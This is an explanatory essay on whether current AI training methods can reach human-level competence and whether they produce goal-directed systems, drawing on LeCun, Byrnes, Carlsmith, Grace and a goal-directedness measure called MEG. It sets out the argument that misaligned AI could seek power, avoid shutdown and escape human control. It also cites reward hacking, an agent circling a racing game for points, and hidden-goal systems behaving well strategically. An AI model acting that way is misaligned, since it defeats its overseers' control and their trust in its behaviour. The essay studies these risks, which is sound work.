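# Capability-level and agency-level critiques of current AI methods

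## Current AI methods and the two doubts about them

Most leading AI systems of 2026, including well-known chatbots and coding assistants, are built with one family of methods. A developer trains a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict human-made text and other data, and then trains it further until it is useful. Critics of these methods make two claims that are easy to confuse. The capability-level claim is that the methods cannot reach human-level competence. The agency-level claim is that they produce competent systems that do not pursue goals of their own.

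Either claim can be true while the other is false, as two imaginary systems show. The first is a machine that answers every question correctly, in any subject, and does nothing else. It picks each answer because the answer is true, regardless of what people will do with it. If current methods had produced this machine, the capability-level claim would be false, but the machine would be fully consistent with the agency-level claim. The second is a small cleaning robot that heads for its charging dock when the battery runs low, steers round a chair in its way, and tries another door when the nearest one is shut. The robot is bad at nearly everything, but it is goal-directed in the sense that it reliably steers toward an outcome from many starting points and past obstacles. If such robots were the best that current methods could produce, the capability-level claim would be true and the agency-level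 claim would be false.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts a system as an agentic planner if it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve its objectives. A system that can only answer questions may pass that test, since it could choose its answers for their effects. A system that merely writes a business plan on request does not pass, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective. So the question-answerer above is aimless because of how it picks its answers, not because it produces only text. As for the robot, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes. It might tidy reliably for years, but she would not expect it to find new routes to a tidy house or to cope in strange surroundings. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat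 to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Goal-directedness therefore comes in degrees, and any dispute over the agency-level claim is partly about how much of it is enough to count.

### How developers make a current system

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network and adjusts it to predict each token from the ones before. The resulting base model does little besides continue patterns. Given one quiz question, it may well produce another, because quiz questions in its training data usually come in lists. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on the later stages of training, gives this example.

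All later training is called post-training, and it often starts with a short stage in which the network learns to imitate good sample answers. In training on human preferences, people then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second network, often a small one, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model toward answers that the second network scores highly. Because this network only approximates human preferences, it can give high scores to padded or flattering answers.

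Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In RL on verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which learned elaborate step-by-step reasoning from rewards for correct answers and correct format, without any human preference data. Agentic RL applies this method to tasks with many steps, in which the model uses tools and acts on an environment.

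A trained model alone only turns an input into an output. The scaffold, ordinary software around the model, supplies a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop that returns the result of each action to the model as its next input. People call the combination an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent partly by its pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. A user may have typed in the goal a minute earlier, so the definition leaves open whether the system has any goals of its own.

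### The argument for misalignment risk

The two claims matter for safety because each denies a link in the standard argument that advanced AI could escape human control. The argument runs as a chain:

1. AI systems become highly capable.
2. These systems pursue goals.
3. The goals are not the ones that their developers or users intended.
4. Pursuing those goals brings the systems into conflict with human control.
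5. The systems are strong enough to win.

The capability-level claim denies link 1 and the agency-level claim denies link 2. Writers divide the chain of argument differently. Grace's version takes superhuman systems as given and starts from the premise that they will be goal-directed. Carlsmith's has six premises, and the first requires three properties at once: advanced capability, agentic planning, and what he calls strategic awareness, meaning a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans ahead to win but models nothing beyond the board.

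Carlsmith's link 1 requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, not that it reach human-level ability at every task. Proof that current methods will always lag behind people at, for instance, folding laundry or learning a new game would therefore support the capability-level claim without weakening link 1.

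Since every link has to hold, the probability of the whole chain is a product in which each factor takes the earlier links as given:

$$P(\text{chain}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1\text{–}3)\times P(5\mid 1\text{–}4)$$

A sequence of events can be no more probable than its least probable step, so a good argument against a single step is useful. Carlsmith's rough estimates for his six premises show where one careful proponent had doubts. In 2021 he estimated a 65 percent chance that it would become possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties before 2070, and about a 5 percent chance that all six premises would hold, ending in catastrophe. This implies a chance of roughly 8 percent that the other five premises all hold if the first does. A year later he raised the total to more than 10 percent. He calls these figures subjective and unstable,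 and they are best read as a description of his uncertainty.

Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend, enters at link 3. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which RL can produce it. First, the reward may be wrong. Designers who wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles that let it collect points forever. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters. It kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters.

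Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more widely, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. By this definition, a chatbot that threatens a user, as an early version of one leading chatbot did, is misaligned whether or not any goal lay behind the threat. Someone who accepts the agency-level claim can therefore consistently expect plenty of misalignment in the wide sense and none in the narrow one. The chain requires a substantial degree of misalignment in the narrow sense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would already have an undesirable goal, but nobody would expect a catastrophe from that.

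The usual explanation of how an unintended goal turns into a conflict over control is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, and systems with almost any other goal could use money too.

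Thorstad argues that this thesis contains two separate claims: that power raises an agent's chance of achieving its goals, and that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Link 4 needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent goal. Link 4 is therefore plausible but unproven. It also depends on link 2, since the thesis applies only to agents with final goals.

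### Four possible worlds

The two claims can be true or false independently, at least in principle. Both can be true, because a system may be competent enough to be useful and still fall well short of a person.

| | Agency-level claim true | Agency-level claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability-level claim true** | AI remains a set of useful but uneven tools: people supply the aims and do the hardest work, and the harm comes from errors and misuse. | Weak agents persist at aims that nobody intended; they waste money and break things, and people can stop them. |
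| **Capability-level claim false** | Machines do expert work on request and serve no end beyond the request, so power goes to whoever does the asking. | Systems at human level or above pursue goals of their own, and a great deal depends on what those goals are. |

Links 1 and 2 both hold only in the bottom right-hand corner, but Carlsmith sets a low bar for link 1, so some dangerous systems could appear in the corner above it. Even in the bottom right, catastrophe is not certain, because links 3 to 5 must also hold. Grace sketches a version of that world in which AI systems trade shares, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast competently, but they follow a learned pattern of behaviour and never try to take over the world to increase Walmart's profits.

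She also sketches the bottom left-hand corner, where customers mostly want systems that transform an input in some known way, such as text or image generators, and companies that set out to build non-agentic AI can easily do so. This world may not last, though. Carlsmith suspects that planning and strategic awareness may emerge as by-products when developers train systems for sophisticated tasks. If he is right, current methods would move out of that corner as they improved, whatever the companies wanted.

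### What "current methods" refers to

Both claims contain the phrase "current methods", whose meaning shifted between 2022 and 2026. A critic of current methods in 2022 was in effect criticizing pretraining, which used far more compute than the other stages of training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3, the base model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Training it to imitate sample answers took another 4.9, and RL on human preferences took 60, or about 1.6 percent of the pretraining figure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a later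 shift toward large amounts of RL on top of a pretrained model.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, illustrates the newer meaning. The larger model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, then trained further to predict a mixture of data that included records of agents at work, so even the predictive part of its training used more than ordinary human writing. After a short period of imitation training, it received $2.6 million worth of RL on coding, office, visual and cybersecurity tasks. At each RL step, the model produced about 25,000 attempts, totaling about three billion tokens. Its score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL. Xiaomi's researchers call RL the central training paradigm.

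Dollars and petaflop/s-days do not convert neatly, and this is one developer's account of its own model, so the comparison does not show how far the balance has moved, but the direction is fairly clear. A February 2026 survey of the field by Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs still helped.

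The shift matters because pretraining gives a network credit for matching what a person wrote, whereas RL on verifiable rewards gives it credit for a result, however it got there. Suppose somebody proved that a network trained only to predict text acquires no aims, and the proof relied on the fact that no outcome in the world ever affected its training. The proof would apply to base models, but not to a model that had also gone through RL for passing tests, because an outcome did affect that model's training. The conclusion might still be true of the newer model, but it would need a new argument.

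The same goes for competence. An argument that prediction cannot take a network beyond what people have already written does not apply to a network that also finds solutions by trial and error. Conversely, Xiaomi's gains during RL are not evidence that pretraining alone would have achieved them.

Older remarks about current systems should therefore be dated. In April 2021, Carlsmith judged that the AI systems of the day were some combination of strategically unaware and incapable of agentic planning. In August 2022, Grace guessed that training most naturally produced something like her reflex-driven house-tidier, but noted that she was describing the situation at the time. Both were talking about systems built before the turn to large-scale RL.

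## The claim that current methods cannot reach human-level competence

People who claim that current methods cannot reach human-level competence often differ on which methods count as current, what level of competence counts as human, and what "cannot" means. Evidence that refutes one version of the claim may therefore not refute another.

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known defender of the claim that current methods cannot reach human-level competence, and he has made it in at least three senses. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building a different kind of AI. First, Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said that nobody would reach human-level AI by "just scaling up" large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks inside chatbots. Someone could agree and still expect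 LLMs with some important addition to get there. Second, in an April 2026 lecture, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Third, in the same lecture, he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach that level as "complete BS", which rules out LLMs however long anyone works on them. He still has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, as he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation.

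The word "LLM" needs similar care. LeCun says in an interview that a pure LLM does not search, because it produces an answer one token at a time and never compares alternatives. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and he says these are no longer pure LLMs. That distinction is fair, but it means that a critic of pure LLMs is talking about something narrower than the products companies now sell, which also rely on RL and a scaffold.

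LeCun takes human-level AI to mean a system with all the capabilities of humans. An article in *Entrepreneur*, *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* (2026), limits the comparison to cognitive tasks, which would leave out physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. It also reports Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's view that today's AI is "jagged", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. A jagged system could do better than a typical person on average and still fall short of LeCun's definition because it lacks a single skill.

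### How much data a child sees

LeCun's most quoted argument compares the text that an LLM learns from with what a small child sees. The slides for his Brown lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, assume a typical training set of 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or 90 terabytes (TB). A person reading for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, and the child's optic nerves have about two million fibres, each of which he takes to carry one byte a second. The child has therefore received

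$$16{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds per hour} \times 2\ \text{MB per second} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

which is slightly more than the LLM. LeCun concludes that human-level AI needs data from the real world as well as text.

The gap used to be much larger. In a lecture at Harvard two years earlier, LeCun (2024) made the same comparison with different inputs:

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
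|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 TB | 90 TB |
| Flow through the optic nerves | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Total seen by age four | about 1,150 TB | about 115 TB |
| Child's total divided by LLM's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

Training sets grew, but most of the change comes from a tenfold cut in LeCun's estimate of how much data each nerve fibre carries. By the newer figures, a model would need about 38 trillion tokens of training data to exceed what the child takes in, and the larger of Xiaomi's MiMo models was already trained on 30 trillion. LeCun presumably would not concede the argument if a model were trained on 40 trillion, so the amount of data cannot be what matters most to him.

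Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision look so alike that the same information would fit into far fewer bytes. Text can be compressed too, though not necessarily by the same factor. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports from a talk in Paris that LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers it dense with information about how the world works.

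Blind children raise a harder problem, because they grow up as intelligent as anyone else without the 115 TB of visual data. LeCun's reply, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that for them "it's touch". That may be right, but he gives no byte count for touch, so the arithmetic no longer supports the argument. The remaining claim is about the kind of data, that a learner needs contact with the physical world through some sense.

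### Prediction and the physical world

LeCun's argument that reading about the physical world is not enough starts from how prediction works. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, no network can know exactly what will come into view, and one that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. People predict in less detail, so someone who drops a bottle expects it to fall and perhaps splash, but does not forecast each droplet. LeCun therefore wants systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out whatever is unpredictable, and AMI Labs is trying to build them.

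He calls the missing component a world model, which predicts the state that would follow from taking a possible action in the present state of the world. A system with a world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions internally and choosing one that leads to the result it needs. His slides describe LLM-based agents as going straight from a situation to an action, with no way to predict what the action will do.

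ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of that description. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* presents it as a challenge to adapt to new interactive environments, which are two-dimensional puzzle games. An agent that could not anticipate the effects of its own actions should do badly at such games, and for a while the leading models did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) noted that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game. When OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol model retain its earlier reasoning and condense older material when space ran short, the model's overall score tripled, and it solved all six levels of that game.

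On 3 September, OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used ARC Prize's standard harness, or scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9 percent that *Entrepreneur* gives for the same model comes from a different harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLM agents have no grasp of consequences, at least if "agent" includes the scaffold.

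However, these games are small and have none of the noise of a kitchen or a busy road, and LeCun's argument is about noise. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he again said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics because those tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much less predictable. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the remarks from the Korea Herald in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

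Astra's score of 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of very difficult mathematics problems, does not contradict LeCun's argument. He begins his slides by granting that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then asks why it cannot clear a dinner table, or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice as a 17-year-old can. He calls this Moravec's paradox, meaning that what people find easy is hard for AI, and the reverse.

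Those are good tests because anyone could see whether a machine passed them. In Seoul he could still point to the lack of a Level 5 car, one that drives itself anywhere without human help, and of a robot that does new tasks without training. But a robot also needs capable hands, affordable parts and a good safety record, and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 17 years moving around in the world. Current methods have not yet produced human physical competence, and it is uncertain how much of this is due to learning mainly from text.

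### Learning after deployment

People get better at a new job as they do it, but an LLM does not improve in the same way, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. A toddler with a new toy can experiment at random, copy a friend or follow a parent's instructions, and decides when to switch. For an AI model, engineers choose the data, the order of the training stages and the rewards, so in effect they do part of the learning. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set cannot solve this, because real life keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the set missed.

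The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this argument for learning over short periods. OpenAI tripled its model's score by letting the model remember more of what it had done, without changing the model itself. Within one puzzle game, good records can replace much of the learning that fixed weights prevent.

The evidence is less encouraging over longer periods. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to give LLMs lasting memory and finds that most store it outside the model, which lets the model look things up but does not give it a stable set of beliefs. It cites Belief-R, a test of whether models revise their conclusions when new information arrives, on which many models showed a trade-off between adaptability and stability. However, much of this literature is old for the field. Two of the systems reviewed, Transformer-XL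 and MemGPT, predate the turn to large-scale RL, so the survey is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

RL changes a model through experience, so a developer could in principle keep training a model while people used it. But RL needs an enormous amount of experience. Xiaomi's model produced three billion tokens at each RL step, which would take a person about 40 years to read full-time, based on LeCun's figures for words per token and reading speed.

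The amount of practice a system needed matters to the capability-level claim only under some standards of competence. If human-level competence means doing what skilled people do, the amount of practice is irrelevant. LeCun's slides define intelligence as the ability to handle new tasks with little or no training, and by that standard needing massive practice is itself a sign of failure. Many disputes over whether a new model has refuted LeCun are about which of these standards to use.

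### The sealed box

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI that would learn somewhat as a brain does, asks in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) how far a system could get if nobody gave it anything more to learn from. He argues that LLMs get almost all their ability from imitative learning, reproducing what humans do in similar situations. He argues that humanity could not have advanced that way, because people invented language, science and industry with no outside source of instruction and with the same brain design as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa.

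In the comments under the essay, Byrnes turns this into a thought experiment about sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks LLMs as we know them could not invent new sciences and technologies in that time, whereas humans did over a similar period.

The models could write down new knowledge and read it when needed, but he doubts that anyone can build on a large body of unfamiliar ideas just by consulting notes. He argues that a series of intelligent adults who had never encountered linear algebra could not invent it if each worked for one hour and left notes for the next. However good the notes were, an hour would be too short to become fluent in matrices, bases and eigenvectors, so nobody would ever be able to add anything.

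The alternative is to keep changing the models themselves, which requires some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, mistakes accumulate over the centuries. Byrnes concludes that the selection must depend on whether the ideas work. Over that time, more of the models' ability would come from this selection and less from imitating humans, so by the end they would hardly be LLMs in today's sense.

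One reader objected that a good enough imitation of humans would include their ability to learn and invent. Byrnes replied with the example of Joe, who spends a month on category theory, a branch of mathematics. An LLM can imitate Joe before and after that month, he says, but it does not learn how Joe changed well enough to teach itself a subject missing from its training data. Another reader doubted that imitation and learning from results are the only ways to learn, since people also learn from observations that merely surprise them. I don't think either exchange settles the matter, because Byrnes's conclusion depends on a prediction about how LLMs generalize, and the box experiment is too large for anyone to run.

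Byrnes's premise about imitation is also less secure than it was. He acknowledges that it is not obvious that post-training adds little, and the papers he cites for that claim date from 2025. Xiaomi's model partly supports the claim, since most of its DeepSWE score came before RL began, but by then it had been trained on records of agents at work as well as on human data.

OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. If the proof holds up, an LLM found something that no person had written down, so LLMs can do more than repeat their training data. Byrnes already agrees that they can go one small step beyond what people have done, as human experts do, but he denies that they can take thousands of such steps, each building on the last, without human input. A proof in an established field is one such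 step, and the FrontierMath problems are also set within fields that people created.

Time horizons have a similar limitation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Long horizons are strong evidence of competence. But METR can only measure a task's length this way if skilled people can already do the task, so even a horizon of several months would not show that a model could found a new science.

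The closest evidence may come from research tasks that give models less and less guidance. ASI-Bench consists of 60 such tasks in 11 scientific fields. When told which method to use, 18 combinations of model and agent software scored an average of about 51 out of 100. With only the objective and the data, the average fell to 26.6, and the best score fell from 72.3 to 51.6. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a November 2026 press release by Unizen AI, a Swedish company advertising its own product's results on the same test. They suggest that current agents depend heavily on people to choose the approach, though the best system still got about half the marks without that help.

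### Which versions survive

The results bear differently on the different versions of the claim:

| Version of the claim | After the results of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| More pretraining alone will not reach human level. | Largely untested, because the leading systems also use RL and scaffolds. |
| LLMs with RL and a scaffold cannot match experts at any hard intellectual work. | Refuted in mathematics, where people can check the answers. |
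| These systems cannot cope with anything unfamiliar. | Refuted for small puzzle games; open for messier surroundings. |
| These systems cannot match people at physical tasks. | True so far; nobody has shown that it must stay true. |
| These systems cannot build up new fields of knowledge unaided. | Untested, with some support from the drop in scores on ASI-Bench. |
| No system will reach full human level by 2031. | Undecided, though fast progress on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason for less confidence. |

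Benchmarks can refute a claim that something is impossible but never confirm it, because a low score only describes existing models. OpenAI had puzzled over its previous model's low marks less than two months before GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent. The claim that current methods can never reach human level therefore needs an argument about how the methods work. LeCun and Byrnes both provide one, but they point to different faults. LeCun thinks LLMs lack an understanding of the world, while Byrnes thinks they plainly have deep knowledge but lack a way to keep extending it.

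Both arguments would also be easier to test if the critics said in advance which additions would still count as current methods. Suppose that in 2028 a developer attaches a world model trained on video to an LLM, and the combination can clear a dinner table. LeCun could reasonably say that he had been right, since the LLM needed the extra part, while his opponents could just as reasonably say that the world model was one more component added to an LLM, like the scaffold.

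### What the claim does not cover

No version in the table is about goals. Finding out whether a system has goals requires examining how it chooses its actions, which a FrontierMath score does not measure.

The claim also does not cover what comes after current methods. Byrnes expects LLMs to keep depending on imitation and researchers to reach superintelligence by some other method. The other possibility he sees is that someone changes LLMs so that they learn mainly from results. He believes that either would produce a dangerous system unless researchers first solve problems that are still unsolved. LeCun also expects another method to replace LLMs. AMI Labs hopes to build systems that would search for actions that achieve an objective, but his slides describe these systems as controllable and safe.

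## What makes an AI system goal-directed

Whether current methods produce systems with goals depends on what counts as having a goal, and writers on AI risk disagree even about whether a thermostat has one. Some judge by what a system brings about, a test that a forest fire can pass. Others judge by how a system chooses what to do, which can rule the fire out.

### Three definitions

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, judges whether an AI wants something only by the results it brings about. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he writes that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from a wide range of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one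 spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, he thinks people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, however it worked internally.

Soares's definition of wanting makes no claim about feelings and doesn't specify which outcome a system wants. Early humans behaved as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but their descendants' use of birth control showed that people had wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants. An observer can therefore correctly conclude that a system is steering toward an outcome but be wrong about which one. Soares uses the definition to argue that long tasks require wanting, but someone could accept the definition without accepting that argument.

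Defining goal-directedness as reaching the same outcome under varied conditions leaves open how much variety is enough. A fire can spread across a valley from many starting points and jump streams on the way. Carlsmith credits Grace with using fires as an example of something that meets many proposed definitions of agency without being an agent.

Carlsmith's own definition of an agentic planner excludes fires because it concerns how a system picks its actions. His model case is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who knows which actions lead to which results and chooses accordingly. A system qualifies if it works enough like this person that we can predict its behavior in the same way. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, but not thermostats or robots that twitch at random.

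Carlsmith's definition is otherwise loose. An agentic planner need not maximize any mathematical function or plan all the time, and its objectives may be short-term or vary with circumstances. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that it is easy to tell whether a system qualifies. He left open whether AlphaStar does, though it carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft.

Requiring strategic awareness narrows the class to systems that can predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off, and that use this knowledge in their plans. Many chatbots of 2026 could probably make either prediction well when asked, but that would meet only the first of these two requirements.

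*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals. Their plans can be explicit, as when a chess program compares lines of play, or implicit, as when a chess network proposes a move immediately. Agency depends on the degree of a system's affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to the system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be highly intelligent and still have none. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal.

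Bengio and colleagues set a low bar for goals. In their view, a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has no goal if it simply learns accurate probabilities, but has a preference if it artificially gives one category double weight. A spam filter weighted this way would have a preference but no ability to plan. The low bar causes few problems, since they claim that loss of control requires all three properties. On this account, a network trained only to predict human text has no goal, because modelling what people write does not favour any outcome in the world. Their design for a non-agentic AI relies on the same reasoning. Post-training typically adds goals to such a network.

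### Putting a number on it

None of these definitions provides a way to measure goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. MEG is how much better one can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

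The goal takes the form of a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. A system may pursue a goal clumsily, so the method has to allow for every level of competence. For each level of success that the system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that reaches it on average and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single choice to make, these policies have the form

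$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

where $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is an action open to it, and $\beta$ is a measure of how reliably it picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, at very high $\beta$ the system almost always does what serves the goal best, and at negative values it works against the goal. The score of the actual policy $\pi$ is

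$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

$\Pi_U$ is the set of model policies for the goal $U$, each $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the system has when making that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the goal hypothesis's prediction, and the second scores a prediction made by chance. The maximum selects the model policy that fits best.

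Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is and gets a utility of +1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time.

1. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69.
2. The best-fitting cheese-seeker also heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time. Solving $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})=0.8$ gives $\beta=\log 2\approx 0.69$.
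3. The average logarithm of its predictions is $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx -0.50$.
4. MEG is therefore $-0.50-(-0.69)=0.19$.

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero. The score is best read as the amount of evidence that the mouse is seeking the cheese. A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 percent of the time scores a total of 1.9 over ten runs. If it goes toward the cheese eight times and away twice, that record is about seven times as probable if the mouse is seeking the cheese as if it is choosing at random. A perfect mouse passes 1.9 after only three runs, so totals from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

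Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs toward it, because its behaviour is just as far from chance. If the goal is unknown, researchers can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. For an agent that follows instructions, the candidate goals have to take the instruction into account, because otherwise an assistant that fetches whatever people ask for would look aimless.

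Researchers must also choose which features of the world the goal could concern. Any fixed behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so the measure is informative only if the candidate goals concern something other than the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it pointless to compute a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. If researchers overlook what the system is really steering toward, the score can be misleadingly low.

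MEG also gives the top score for the goal of making the room as hot as possible to a heater that is stuck on, because that goal would require the heater to stay on. MEG cannot distinguish this heater from one that would find a way around a blown fuse, whereas Soares's obstacles would. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe behaviour only under the conditions in which it was measured, and suggest that deliberately changing the conditions may help to separate true goals from spurious ones. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that the computation may be intractable in much larger settings.

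### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For example, a mouse that runs through a grid to reach cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might or might not pursue cheese that it couldn't eat until tomorrow. Each added condition describes a different goal, and the same few runs fit many of these goals.

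They also object that the mathematics assumes a single agent in a world that does not respond to it. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to expect, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They argue that looking inside the system does not fix the measurement, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but that program did no better than chance.

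These arguments are not equally strong. The networks in the experiment only sorted data points into classes, and the probing program read their raw weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead decode the signals inside a working agent and compare them with what it does. They agree that behaviour alone is not enough, because an incompetent system can look aimless and a system with hidden goals may behave well when that serves those goals.

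Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a grid with no cheese, in which a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one searching for cheese. They infer that the definition would count any agent as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. But MEG gives that mouse a score of zero, which means there is no evidence that it has a goal, not that it has none.

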